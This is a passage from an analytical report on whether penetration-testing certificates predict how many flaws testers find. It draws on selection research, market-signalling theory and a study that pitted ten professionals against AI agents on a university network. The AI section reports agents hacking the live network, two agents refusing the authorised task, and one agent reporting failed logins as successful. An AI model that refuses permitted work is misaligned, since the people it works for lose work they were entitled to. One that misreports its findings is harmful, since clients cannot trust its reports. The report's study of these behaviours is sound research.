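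NCSC's remaining sources are weaker evidence of missed flaws. Clients can say whether the testers were punctual, caused an outage or wrote a useful report, but not what they missed. The annual report to NCSC follows a template whose contents the Standard doesn't describe, and in any case a firm can't report flaws it didn't find.

The most severe sanction is removal from CHECK. The older rules explicitly threaten termination only for failures that are easy to prove, such as not producing a report, not sending it to NCSC or refusing to let NCSC observe. If NCSC had concerns about a firm's service, it would ask for improvements, then monitor the firm more closely, and could finally start a dispute procedure. Removal would be costly for a firm that depends on public-sector work. The Government Commercial Agency's *Call-Off Schedule 9E*, a set of security terms for government contracts, defines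 a CHECK provider as a company that NCSC has certified and that holds "Green Light" status.

### What many reports could show together

NCSC could learn more about missed flaws by comparing the reports it collects than by reading any one of them. Suppose one firm tests a council's network in March and another tests it the following February. The second firm finds a weakness that the software's maker had announced two years earlier, on a machine that hasn't changed since the first test. Unless the scope excluded that machine, the first firm missed the weakness. CHECK reports already contain much of the information needed for this comparison, including the dates, the machines in scope, the restrictions and the machines affected by each finding, but the council would have to confirm that the machine hadn't changed.

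NCSC could also compare how often firms find serious flaws. With the invented numbers from the earlier example, a firm of strong testers would report a serious flaw in 45% of its tests and a firm of weak testers in 15%, or about nine and three tests out of twenty. If NCSC looked more closely at any firm that reported serious flaws in five or fewer of its twenty tests, it would pick out the weak firm about 93% of the time and the strong firm about 6% of the time.

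Real comparisons would be messier. A firm whose clients run their networks well would report few serious flaws however good its testers were, so NCSC would have to compare tests of similar systems. Firms that knew about the rule might also exaggerate their ratings. Neither method would catch a flaw that every firm overlooks. But NCSC already has the reports, and its data science team analyses them for national trends. Its guide for buyers doesn't mention using the reports to estimate how much each firm misses.

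### CREST's accreditation of firms

CREST relies on less direct evidence. A firm applies through an online portal and submits evidence that it meets the requirements. CREST describes its general form as covering staff vetting, contractors, quality, information security, contracts and complaints. A separate form for penetration testing covers how the firm prepares, scopes and carries out the work, what happens after the technical work, and how client information is stored and destroyed. CREST also reviews the firm's methodologies for the particular service.

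CREST rejects any firm with less than £500,000 of professional indemnity insurance, which pays out when a client suffers from a firm's bad advice or negligence. Cover between £500,000 and £2.5 million counts as a "minor exception", and a firm may have no more than three of those per application. CREST says contractors may take part in its tests if they follow the accredited firm's procedures, and the firm must attest in its application that they will.

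Membership lasts a year. To renew it, a firm pays the fee and confirms that it still complies, and CREST says that renewal includes periodic reassessment. The firm also chooses one of three membership tiers. CREST's *About Membership* ties this choice to the firm's business needs, such as its number of offices and services, so the tier is not a rating of the firm's quality.

CREST goes further for security operations centres, the teams that watch a client's network for signs of attack. A qualified auditor carries out a detailed audit within six months of the application, according to CREST's announcement that it would offer the audits remotely.

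A reviewer who reads a firm's written method could notice that it has no step for finding machines missing from the client's inventory, a gap that would affect every test the firm carried out. But the reviewer couldn't tell from the method whether a tester had skipped such a step on a particular job. Insurance and complaints procedures help only after a client discovers the omission, and many clients never will. A firm with excellent paperwork and mediocre testers could do well on all of these criteria, though NCSC's reviewers at least see finished work.

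### Schemes abroad and in finance

Under its Cybersecurity Act 2018, Singapore has required businesses to hold a licence to sell penetration tests since April 2022, and trading without one is a criminal offence. The regulator considers whether the applicant and its officers are "fit and proper", which mainly concerns their honesty and past conduct. Licensees must also keep records of each job, so an investigator can find out who tested a system that was later breached. Licensing can keep fraudsters out of the market more firmly than CREST can, but an honest firm that misses most flaws would have little trouble keeping its licence.

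France's national cyber security agency, ANSSI, runs the PASSI scheme, which qualifies firms for several kinds of security audit, including penetration tests. An independent evaluation body assesses both the firm and its individual auditors, whereas Britain divides these tasks among several bodies. The evidence about any one tester still comes largely from an examination.

In India, the government's computer emergency team, CERT-In, keeps a panel of approved security auditors. Applicants have to pass practical tests on systems prepared with known flaws. Because CERT-In knows how many flaws there are, it can work out what share of them an applicant found, which NCSC can't do from a client report. But applicants know they are being tested and can put forward their best people, so a later client may get someone else.

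The US Defense Department has certified the red teams that attack its own networks. A manual issued by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2013 divided the work between the National Security Agency, which evaluated the teams, and Strategic Command, which accredited them to operate. A red team that moves across military networks can do serious harm by accident, so it makes sense to examine its authority and procedures as closely as its skill. Good scores on authority and procedures would be better evidence of whether the team was safe to let in than of how much it would find.

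Financial regulators concentrate on individual tests. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial institutions selected by authorities to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. Testers imitate the attackers most likely to target the institution, and work on its live systems. DORA requires testers to have a good reputation, relevant expertise, an independent assurance report on how they manage risk, and indemnity insurance. They must also either hold a certification from an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework, so they can qualify without a certificate. Some institutions may use their own staff, but they must use outside testers for every third test.

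DORA's tests build on TIBER-EU, a framework the European Central Bank published in 2018. The Bank of England's equivalent, CBEST, relies on CREST-accredited firms. CREST has separate standards for threat-led testing and for the intelligence that guides the simulated attacks.

In these exercises, the authority follows the test from planning to the final report. The institution's defenders usually don't know about the attack while it is under way. Afterwards, the testers and defenders compare what the testers did with what the defenders recorded. This could expose a flaw the testers missed, because the defenders know their own systems and may point out an easier route that the testers never tried. It can't expose a route that neither side knows about. The testers also don't try to find every weakness. They follow a few chosen scenarios towards a few important systems, so a flaw outside those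 scenarios could remain even after a successful test.

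## What selection theory says a pass can predict

Without follow-up studies of certificate holders, the nearest evidence on what a pass predicts comes from hiring tests for other jobs. Psychologists have long measured the predictive validity of these tests, which is the correlation between people's scores and their job performance. It is 0 if scores don't predict performance at all and 1 if they predict it perfectly. Its square is the share of the variation in performance that scores account for, so a test with a validity of 0.33 accounts for about 11%.

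### Estimates from other jobs

The best-known recent estimates of how well selection methods predict job performance come from Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022). Their *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* recalculates earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others). Three of the methods it covers resemble parts of the penetration-testing examinations. In a work sample, the candidate does a piece of the real job under observation, which is roughly what happens in CREST's CRT. A job-knowledge test measures factual knowledge, as the multiple-choice CPSA does. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers against a fixed standard. The Cyber Scheme's CSTM interview, which the assessor marks item by item, comes close.

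| Method | Studies (people) | Raw correlation | Corrected estimate | Middle 80% of settings | 1998 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work samples | 54 (10,469) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Job-knowledge tests written for the job | 59 (3,965) | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Structured interviews | 105 (7,864) | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 | 0.51 |

The last column comes from a much-cited summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. The corrected estimates allow for unreliable measures of performance, which are usually supervisors' ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same employee agree only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.6, and this lowers the measured correlation between test and performance. Dividing the raw correlation by the square root of 0.6 corrects for this. For job-knowledge tests, the result is 0.31 / 0.775 = 0.40.

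These validity estimates are averages over many occupations and aren't specific to penetration testing, because Sackett and colleagues left out meta-analyses of single job families. The fifth column shows how much validity varies from one setting to another. The validity of an examination for testers could fall anywhere in those ranges, or outside them.

The order of the three methods is also uncertain, because the underlying studies covered different jobs and measured performance differently. Separate meta-analyses had rated tests of cognitive ability (0.51) well above assessment centres (0.37), where candidates work through simulated tasks. When researchers gave both to the same people and used the same measure of performance, assessment centres predicted it better (0.44 against 0.22). So the table is no reason to think that the CPSA predicts better than the CRT.

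The format of an interview matters more. Unstructured interviews have an estimated validity of only 0.19, compared with 0.42 for structured ones. The peer interview for a professional title could therefore add a lot or very little, depending on whether interviewers ask set questions and score the answers. If a practical examination has a validity of 0.33 and its scores correlate at 0.3 (an assumed figure) with those of a structured interview, the best weighting of the two would have a validity of about 0.47.

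Supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of coverage, the quality that matters most here, because supervisors read what testers found and don't see what they missed. An exam that picks out people who write clearly and finish on time could therefore predict those ratings quite well and still be a weak guide to coverage. Work samples also measure what people can do when watched for a few hours, which may differ from what they usually do over months of routine jobs.

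### What a validity of 0.33 would mean for a buyer

Suppose that exam scores and field quality both follow a bell curve among candidates and correlate at 0.33, and that 40% of candidates pass. The 40% is an assumption. All figures below are in standard deviations from the average candidate.

The top 40% of a bell curve begins 0.253 above the average, where the height of the curve is 0.386. The average score is therefore 0.386 / 0.40 = 0.966 among those who pass and −0.386 / 0.60 = −0.644 among those who fail. Expected quality is the score multiplied by the correlation:

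passers: 0.33 × 0.966 ≈ 0.32

failers: 0.33 × −0.644 ≈ −0.21

Next comes the spread. The variance of scores among passers is 1 + 0.253 × 0.966 − 0.966² ≈ 0.312, and the variance of their quality is

1 − 0.33² × (1 − 0.312) ≈ 0.925.

The square root of this is 0.96, so certified testers vary in quality almost as much as all candidates do. The same calculation for candidates who fail gives a variance of 0.937.

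If we pick one passer and one failer at random, the passer is better by 0.53 on average, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.925 + 0.937) ≈ 1.36. Since 0.53 / 1.36 ≈ 0.39, the passer is the better tester about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The table repeats the calculation with a correlation of 0.6, which is higher than any average in the recent estimates and higher than the old figure for work samples.

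| | Correlation 0.33 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality of passers | +0.32 | +0.58 |
| Average quality of failers | −0.21 | −0.39 |
| Spread of quality among passers, compared with all candidates | 96% | 87% |
| Chance that a random passer is better than a random failer | 65% | 78% |
| Passers who come from the better half of candidates | 63% | 75% |
| Chance that a serious flaw remains after a passer's clean report | 24% | 20% |

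The last row returns to the example of the council that receives a clean report, counting the better half of candidates as strong testers and the rest as weak. If the council knows nothing about its tester, the chance of a remaining flaw is 29%. Learning that the tester passed lowers it to 24%, or to 20% with the better examination. Knowing for certain that the tester was strong would lower it to 9%. So even a good examination would leave the council with most of its doubt about a clean report.

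An examining body could raise the pass mark instead of improving the exam. At a correlation of 0.33, passing only 10% of candidates would raise the average quality of those who pass to 0.58 standard deviations above the mean, the same as with the better exam and 40% passing. But about three-quarters of the best tenth of testers would fail, which might be tolerable for a small elite grade but not for one that every government test requires.

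### Why a study of certificate holders would understate the link

A researcher might try to measure an examination's validity by comparing the marks of people who passed with the quality of their work. This would be possible with CREST's CCT, because holders know their section scores and could volunteer them.

A correlation measured only among people who passed would be too low. Their scores vary less than those of all candidates, while the other causes of good and bad testing vary nearly as much. Because of this effect, called range restriction, the correlation among passers in the worked example would be 0.33 × 0.558 / 0.962 ≈ 0.19, where 0.558 is the standard deviation of their scores. A true correlation of 0.6 would shrink to 0.39. A researcher who also knew the spread of scores among all candidates could reverse the calculation to recover the true correlation.

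A comparison of certified and uncertified testers at the same firms could have a similar problem. A firm that hires someone without a certificate presumably saw other evidence of skill, such as a strong portfolio. The uncertified testers in the sample would then be more skilled than uncertified testers in general, and the certificate would look less informative than it is.

Range restriction also accounts for much of the fall from the 1998 estimates. Work samples are an exception, because their newer figure comes from a newer meta-analysis that did not correct for it. In the meta-analysis of job-knowledge tests, the original researchers raised their figure from 0.40 to 0.62 by assuming that employers had hired the top-scoring half of applicants. Sackett and colleagues rejected this correction because no data supported the assumption.

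Their broader objection is that earlier researchers often measured how much hiring narrowed the spread of scores in studies of applicants, then applied the same correction to studies of existing employees, where the narrowing should be much smaller. Employers hired those employees by some other method, so scores on the new test should vary almost as much among them as among applicants. If the old method correlates at 0.5 with the new test and the employer took the top 30%, the spread of scores falls only to about 90% of the original. Of the 54 work-sample studies, 53 tested employees.

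Researchers still dispute the new ranking. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) call it "flawed and misleading" in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, and argue that differences between methods may partly reflect different amounts of uncorrected range restriction. Other critics, Ones and Viswesvaran, pointed out that cognitive tests show similar raw correlations in studies of applicants and of employees, which suggests similar restriction in both. In *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, Sackett's team conceded that its loose terminology had added to the confusion, but maintained that restriction among employees is often negligible.

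*Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing* (2025) supports Sackett's side. It compared applicants with incumbents at two large financial institutions, in samples of 2,942 and 2,880, and found no significant difference in validity. Correcting for range restriction would probably have overestimated validity. Both groups were consumers, not employees, so the evidence about hiring is indirect.

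If the critics are right, the true validity of work samples is higher than 0.33. Sackett's own calculations show that a generous allowance for range restriction among employees adds about 0.02 to the average estimate. Even if the validity were 0.6, the council would still face a 20% chance that its clean report had missed something.

### Certificates as signals

Economists instead ask how certificates change the behaviour of buyers and sellers. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed that a qualification can be informative even if earning it teaches nothing useful, provided that able people can obtain it more easily. Employers then have reason to pay its holders more, and less able people don't find it worth the effort.

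The Cyber Scheme's exam for team leaders shows how this could work. It costs £1,600 before tax, and candidates pay full price for each retake. With hypothetical pass rates of 80% per attempt for a strong tester and 20% for a weak one, the strong tester would pay £2,000 on average to pass and the weak one £8,000. If the certificate is worth £5,000 to its holder, only the strong tester should take the exam.

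The separation fails if the certificate is worth more than £8,000, because then the weak tester should also keep trying. A certificate that opens up government work could easily be worth that much. The separation also fails if an employer pays for every attempt, although repeated failure would still take up the candidate's time and perhaps try the employer's patience.

### Minimum standards

Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) deals with markets where buyers can't judge quality before they pay, or sometimes afterwards. George Akerlof argued in 1970 that good sellers leave such markets because buyers will pay only for average quality.

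Suppose a strong penetration test costs a firm £10,000 to carry out and is worth £14,000 to the client, while a weak one costs £4,000 and is worth £5,000. If half the firms are strong and clients can't tell which, a test is worth £9,500 to them on average. Strong firms can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market, and the price falls to £5,000 for the weak tests that remain.

A minimum standard that kept out weak firms would bring the strong ones back, and even a poor examination might be enough. With a validity of 0.33, 63% of those who pass are strong, so a certified test is worth 0.63 × £14,000 + 0.37 × £5,000 = £10,670 on average, which covers a strong firm's costs. Strong firms can cover their costs as long as at least about 56% of certified firms are strong. An examination could therefore keep strong firms in business even if it gives a council little help in judging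 a particular clean report.

Leland argued that minimum standards help most when buyers care a great deal about quality and place little value on poor service, when demand doesn't depend much on price, and when better quality is cheap to provide. Government departments with classified data are probably buyers of this kind. A small charity that wants a cheap test might be worse off if the law banned such tests, but CHECK avoids this by leaving the rest of the market open. Leland also warned that a profession that sets its own entry standard is likely to set it too high, since scarcity raises its members' income.

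### When a certificate attracts the worst sellers

At the same invented prices, an uncertified firm gets £5,000 for a test and a certified one gets £10,670. Certification raises a strong firm's profit per test from nothing to £670, and a weak firm's from £1,000 to £6,670, a gain more than eight times as large. Weak firms therefore have the most reason to keep applying, and if enough of them pass, strong firms fall below 56% of those certified and leave again.

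Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, looked for this effect among websites that displayed seals of trustworthiness. He reasoned that a seal should raise a buyer's confidence only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones. To judge which sites were trustworthy, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

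Among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one. TRUSTe had certified 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites (50 of 13,198) and 0.17% of the trustworthy ones (874 of 516,183). The difference remained significant after Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

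TRUSTe relied mostly on sites' own statements, and the sites it approved paid its fee. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. None of its first 28 members, in January 1998, were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 were. For this comparison, Edelman had to assume that sites' behaviour hadn't changed between those dates and SiteAdvisor's measurements.

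TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both claims could be true even if bad sites were more likely to apply. A better objection is that TRUSTe certified privacy practices and had no rule against heavy emailing or bundled spyware, so a site could follow every TRUSTe rule and still fail the SiteAdvisor tests that the study used. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

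A stricter certifier, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy, but the numbers are too small to show that its seal was informative. Among the more complex sites, certified sites were estimated to be less likely to be trustworthy than uncertified ones, though the difference was not significant. Its checks were slow, few sites joined, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

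Penetration-testing schemes differ from TRUSTe in ways that should help. Candidates have to break into machines rather than describe their own skills, and examining bodies collect a fee whether or not the candidate passes. NCSC charges firms nothing for CHECK membership. The risk is greater where a body relies on applicants' own evidence and earns its income from members, as CREST does when it accredits firms. Competition could also weaken standards, because candidates can choose between equivalent examinations from CREST and The Cyber Scheme and have an incentive to take the easier one.

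Bad seals should eventually lose their value as buyers learn to ignore them. Edelman suggests that they survive because some buyers learn slowly or trust them naively. Buyers of penetration tests would learn especially slowly, because a missed flaw may never come to light. Repeating his comparison for testers would require an independent measure of quality, such as the number of flaws that certified and uncertified testers find in the same system.

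## Comparisons of testers on the same target

The most direct way to learn whether certified testers find more is to give several testers the same system and compare their reports. Clients seldom pay for this. In 2025, researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI did this, mainly to compare people with AI agents. They also published each participant's certificates and findings, so anyone can compare the two.

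### Ten professionals on one university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to test the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks held about 8,000 machines, some of them reachable only from inside. Each tester received a student-level account and the same attack machine, and the researchers asked for at least ten hours' work. Ten hours allows 4.5 seconds per machine, so testers had to scan automatically and then choose where to look.

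The test was more realistic than any of the examinations, because the network was in daily use and nobody had a list of its flaws. But most commercial tests last one or two weeks, and the university's IT staff knew about this one and allowed actions they would normally have blocked.

To compare the testers, the researchers gave each valid finding a number of points and added them up:

total score = sum over findings of (technical complexity + severity weight)

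The severity weight is 8 for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational. Technical complexity combines two ratings from 1 to 10, one for how hard the flaw is to detect (D) and one for how hard it is to exploit (E). A tester earns D + E for exploiting the flaw, or D − 0.2 × E for only confirming that it exists.

The lowest-scoring professional, P7, reported three flaws:

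- The first was a default password on TinyPilot devices, which let someone operate another computer remotely. It was critical, with D and E both 3, so it earned 3 + 3 + 8 = 14.
- The second let users of those devices run commands as an administrator without a password. It was a medium risk with the same complexity, and earned 3 + 3 + 3 = 9.
- The third was a remote desktop that needed no password, a low risk with D = 2 and E = 8. P7 did not exploit it, so it earned 2 − 1.6 + 2 = 2.4.

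The total is 25.4. The highest-scoring professional, P1, reached 111.4. Each tester reported between 3 and 13 valid findings, including at least one critical flaw.

Oddly, the formula doesn't deduct points for invalid reports, and it gives a flaw that the tester doesn't exploit fewer points the harder it would be to exploit. The researchers also chose to reward complexity, though they acknowledge that ordinary penetration testing gives priority to flaws that are easy to exploit. A client might have preferred P4 to P1, since they found the same number of flaws but P4 had 64 severity points and P1 had 44. The choice of formula matters less at the bottom of the ranking, where P6 and P7 come last by total score, severity and number of findings.

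P4's score also seems to be wrong. The study's list of findings gives P4 six critical flaws, which would make 72 severity points and a total of 93.8, not 85.8. That would move P4 from third to second among the professionals. The severity scores calculated from the same list match the study's scores for the other nine.

### How little their findings overlapped

The ten professionals made 69 valid reports of 49 different flaws. The total number of flaws in the network is unknown but must be at least 49, so even P1 and P4, with 13 findings each, found at most 27% of them. The average tester found at most 14%, and P7 found at most 6%. A client might judge the testers more favourably than these figures suggest, because the testers were told to look for severe flaws first and use their own judgement about the rest.

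Two flaws account for much of the overlap. Eight of the ten testers got into a Windows machine through a TinyPilot device, and six found a default password on Dell's remote server management tools. Testers reported the other 47 flaws only about 55 times in total.

Some flaws that only one tester found were serious. Only P2 found that anyone could type database commands into a university web application and extract users' credentials, which the researchers rated critical. If that had been the network's only serious flaw, a client who hired one of the other nine testers might well have received a report that listed no serious flaws. A second tester also adds more when testers' findings overlap little.

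The testers' severity ratings varied too. They matched the final ratings for 43 of the 69 valid findings, were too low for 19 and were too high for 7. Five of the six people who found the default Dell password rated it high, while the researchers rated it critical. P3 found a staff and student directory that exposed 27,000 users and rated it informational, the lowest grade, but the researchers rated it critical as well. A client who fixed flaws in the order of P3's ratings would have left that one until last. The researchers could ask the university how much damage a flaw could do, which a tester can only partly judge from outside.

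The study gives some hints about why the results differed so much. The time testers spent actively typing didn't correlate with success. According to Lin and colleagues, the best performers combined automatic scans with thorough manual analysis, while weaker ones relied on tools without validating the output. Even P2, who came second, noted early on that a directory server was worth investigating later but never went back to it, and other testers reported that server as vulnerable.

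### Certificates against scores

The table combines the study's list of qualifications with its scores. Participants reported their own certificates and their published flaws, meaning those listed in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

| Tester | Total score | Valid findings | Certificates listed | Published flaws: severity, users of the affected software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 111.4 | 13 | OSCP, OSWE, OSED, OSEP, OSWA, OSWP, OSCC, OSTH | Critical and high; 500,000 to 1.5 million |
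| P2 | 90.0 | 8 | CRTO, GCPN, GSE, GMOB, GICSP | High; 10,000 to 50,000 |
| P4 | 85.8 | 13 | CRTO, CASP, GRID, GCIP, GICSP, GWAPT, Pentest+ | Critical and high; over 1.5 million |
| P5 | 68.4 | 7 | OSCP, CBBH, CPTS | Critical and high; 500,000 to 1.5 million |
| P3 | 65.0 | 7 | OSCP | Medium; over 5,000 |
| P8 | 53.0 | 4 | CRTO | None listed; tests for a security firm |
| P9 | 48.0 | 5 | OSWE, AWS Security Specialty | Critical; 500,000 to 1.5 million |
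| P10 | 39.0 | 6 | CRTO | None listed; client work is confidential |
| P6 | 26.4 | 3 | OSCP | Critical; over 5,000 |
| P7 | 25.4 | 3 | OSCP, Pentest+ | None listed; works for a defence contractor |

The certificates beginning with OS come from OffSec, and CRTO is a certificate in red-team operations. Nobody listed a CREST or Cyber Scheme certificate, so the study contains no direct evidence about the British examinations.

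The five people who listed the OSCP include both the highest scorer and the two lowest. They averaged 59.3 points, against 63.2 for the other five, but their median was higher, at 65.0 against 53.0. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in averages runs from 49 points lower for the OSCP holders to 41 points higher, so these results are compatible with the certificate being very useful, useless or anything in between.

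A group this small would often mislead even if the certificate were informative. In the earlier worked example, with a validity of 0.33, people who passed were better than people who failed by about half a standard deviation. With five people in each group, the better group would still score lower about one time in five, even if scores measured quality perfectly. A study would need roughly 50 testers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Everyone here also listed at least one certificate, so there were no uncertified testers to compare against. The five without the OSCP had passed other examinations, some of them probably harder.

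P1 had done extensive reconnaissance on the university's public systems before receiving the attack machine, and the researchers say this sped up P1's progress. Without P1, the OSCP holders' average falls to 46.3, but excluding the best performer of five is not a fair correction either. The researchers also chose the ten testers after a questionnaire on their qualifications and the flaws they had published, which may have narrowed the range of skill in the group.

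The number of certificates predicts total score better than the OSCP alone. The four people with the most certificates are also the four highest scorers. The rank correlation between number of certificates and total score is 0.73, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. With ten people, two unrelated orderings would reach about 0.65 in either direction one time in twenty, so this result is somewhat unlikely to be chance. Without P1, the correlation falls to 0.62.

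But other answers on the same questionnaire correlate with scores about as well. Participants rated their own skills from 0 to 10, and the rank correlation with their score is 0.79 for their web hacking rating, higher than for certificates, and 0.58 for their overall hacking rating. With only ten participants, testing enough predictors is likely to turn up a strong correlation by chance. Someone with eight certificates probably also has more experience, more interest in the subject and an employer willing to pay, and any of these could explain the result even if the examinations don't measure skill.

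A tester's CV may be a poor guide to performance, as P3 and P6 show. Both listed the OSCP as their only certificate, rated themselves 6 for overall skill and for web hacking, and had published a flaw in software with over 5,000 users. P6's flaw was more severe, but on the university network P3 scored 65.0 and P6 scored 26.4.

Lin and colleagues describe certificates as reliable indicators of competence, but they base this on surveys of pay and employers' preferences rather than on their own participants' scores.

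### Where the AI agents ranked

The researchers ran several AI agents on the same network. Each agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands, keep notes and divide up work. Their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor that delegates tasks to other agents and a component that tries to reproduce each finding before submission. They ran ARTEMIS for 16 hours but counted only the first 10, to match the human testers.

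The table ranks the agents among all 15 people and agents that scored. The last column shows the share of problems each agent solved on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles that works rather like an exam.

| Agent | Models | Total score | Rank of 15 | Valid reports | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, second version (A2) | Five supervisor models in turn, with Claude Sonnet 4 doing the delegated work | 95.2 | 2 | 9 of 11 | Not given |
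| ARTEMIS, first version (A1) | GPT-5 | 53.2 | 7 | 6 of 11 | 48.6% |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 38.6 | 11 | 4 of 7 | Not given |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 | 14 | 4 of 7 | 35% |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 19.4 | 15 | 4 of 5 | 45.9% |

Only P1 scored higher than A2. Three other agents scored nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck in early reconnaissance.

The Cybench figures are a small test of whether an examination predicts performance in the field. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS and CyAgent solved nearly the same share of the Cybench puzzles, but ARTEMIS scored almost three times as much on the real network. CyAgent did better on the puzzles with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4, but slightly worse on the network. Persistence explains part of the mismatch between puzzle and network results. CyAgent stopped in under two hours and Codex within 20 minutes, while ARTEMIS kept going.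 Short puzzles hardly measure persistence, and neither do the practical examinations. The comparison rests on one run per agent, so the smaller differences could be luck.

These results also show that certifying a model alone would be of limited use. GPT-5 scored 19.4, 38.6 or 53.2 depending on the scaffold, so a test would have to cover the model and scaffold together, and the result might not hold if either changed.

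ARTEMIS missed some flaws that people found. To check whether it lacked the technical skill, Lin and colleagues gave A1 up to two hours on each of four such flaws, at five levels of hint. It found every flaw at least once, but with only general information or the name of the machine, it found the target in one of eight attempts. They conclude that its main difficulty was recognising where a flaw might be, not carrying out the attack. CREST's CRT also leaves out this skill.

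Agents and people made different mistakes. ARTEMIS had trouble with tasks that required clicking through a graphical interface, and missed the TinyPilot route into Windows that eight people found. It also reported failed logins as successful because the server returned a message that normally means success. But both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old Dell management device that none of the ten people did. Modern browsers refused to open the device's page because its encryption was obsolete, and ARTEMIS ran a command that ignored the problem. The people all gave up at that point, so testers with similar tools can evidently miss the same weakness.

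A1 cost $18.21 an hour to run and A2 cost $59, which Lin and colleagues compare with about $60 an hour for a professional tester in the US. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models are much stronger at hacking, so the agents would probably place higher if the comparison were repeated. Their low cost also makes it easier to collect evidence about them, since a researcher can run the same agent on fifty targets but would struggle to hire one tester for fifty jobs.

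### Targets with planted flaws

Unlike a live network, a target that researchers build themselves has a known number of flaws.

*Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing* is an undated account by someone who built a login page with two serious flaws and hired seven freelancers, at prices from $20 to $400, to test it. Neither flaw was hard to exploit, but automated tools wouldn't find them. One was a misspelt instruction in the page's reply to the browser. A tester who read the reply closely could correct the spelling and gain administrator access. The other looked like a common database weakness but was a fixed password hidden in deliberately confusing code.

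None of the seven freelancers found both flaws. The two who claimed to hold the OSCP found one each, and the other five found neither. Three of those five claimed the Certified Ethical Hacker certificate (CEH) from the company EC-Council. If the OSCP were unrelated to success, there would be a 1 in 21 chance that the two successful testers were the two who claimed it.

That is weak evidence for the OSCP. The buyer didn't verify the certificates. One of the two charged $400, four times as much as anyone else, and may have worked longer. The other charged $40, and two freelancers who charged more than that found nothing, so price can't explain the whole result. He also misdiagnosed the flaw he found as the common database weakness, and a client who followed that diagnosis would have tried to fix the wrong thing.

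The login page's reply contained a script that would secretly download and run a program on the tester's own computer. One freelancer, who was among the three claiming the CEH, ran the script, although his report said he had checked it for security problems.

In another study, researchers hired 30 developers to look for flaws in the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a marking scheme that ignored false reports would favour candidates who report everything that looks suspicious. Reading code differs from penetration testing, where the tester usually works without the code and can test whether an attack works. The professionals on the university network made very few false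 reports, with 69 of their 71 submissions valid and one of the other two a duplicate.

### Scripted and exploratory testing

Comparisons of methods also matter for certification. If scripted testing found as much as free exploration, a certificate could cover the procedure instead of the tester.

*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compared four techniques on OpenMRS, a medical-records system with nearly four million lines of code. In scripted manual testing, analysts wrote test cases from a published security standard and then carried them out. In exploratory manual testing, they invented tests as they went. The other two techniques used automated tools, one kind to attack the running system and the other to search its source code for suspicious patterns.

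The source-code tools found the most vulnerabilities, but exploratory testing found more severe ones. Every technique found some flaws that the others missed. The two manual techniques roughly matched or exceeded the automatic ones in vulnerabilities found per hour. Elder and colleagues advise an organisation that wants to find every vulnerability to use as many techniques as its resources allow.

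Four graduate students spent a combined eleven months full-time and twenty months part-time on the comparison, with help from an undergraduate and from assignments in a large security course. The comparison follows earlier work by Austin and colleagues on smaller medical-records systems, none above 500,000 lines of code.

The study suggests that a certification scheme that checked only whether testers followed a script would assess the part of the work less likely to find the worst flaws. NCSC's annexes partly avoid this by letting testers choose their attacks. But Elder and colleagues compared techniques on a single system, and students did much of the work, so the results may differ for professionals, who know from experience which scripts to abandon. The study also did not compare certified with uncertified testers. Scripted tests have one clear advantage for buyers, which is that someone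 else can repeat them and see whether they give the same result.

### Competitions as repeated comparisons

The Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition in the United States compares testers on a common target every year. According to *penetration testing*, a page by Stanford Applied Cyber, a university group that competes, every team of six attacks the same configuration of machines. They attack on the first day, write the report overnight and present it the next morning. Judges deduct points when a team goes out of scope or interrupts normal business traffic. The competition therefore tests several skills that practical examinations tend to leave out, including explaining risks to executives and taking care not to break things.

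For *An Examination of Industry Standards of Success within Penetration Testing Groups*, Ducoste, Bleiman and colleagues interviewed 18 teams from the 2018 and 2019 national events about why they had succeeded or failed. All 18 mentioned the quality of their findings, by which they mostly meant flaws that led to further flaws, and 12 mentioned the quantity. The teams also credited factors missing from the industry's written standards, such as their skills and the relationships between their members.

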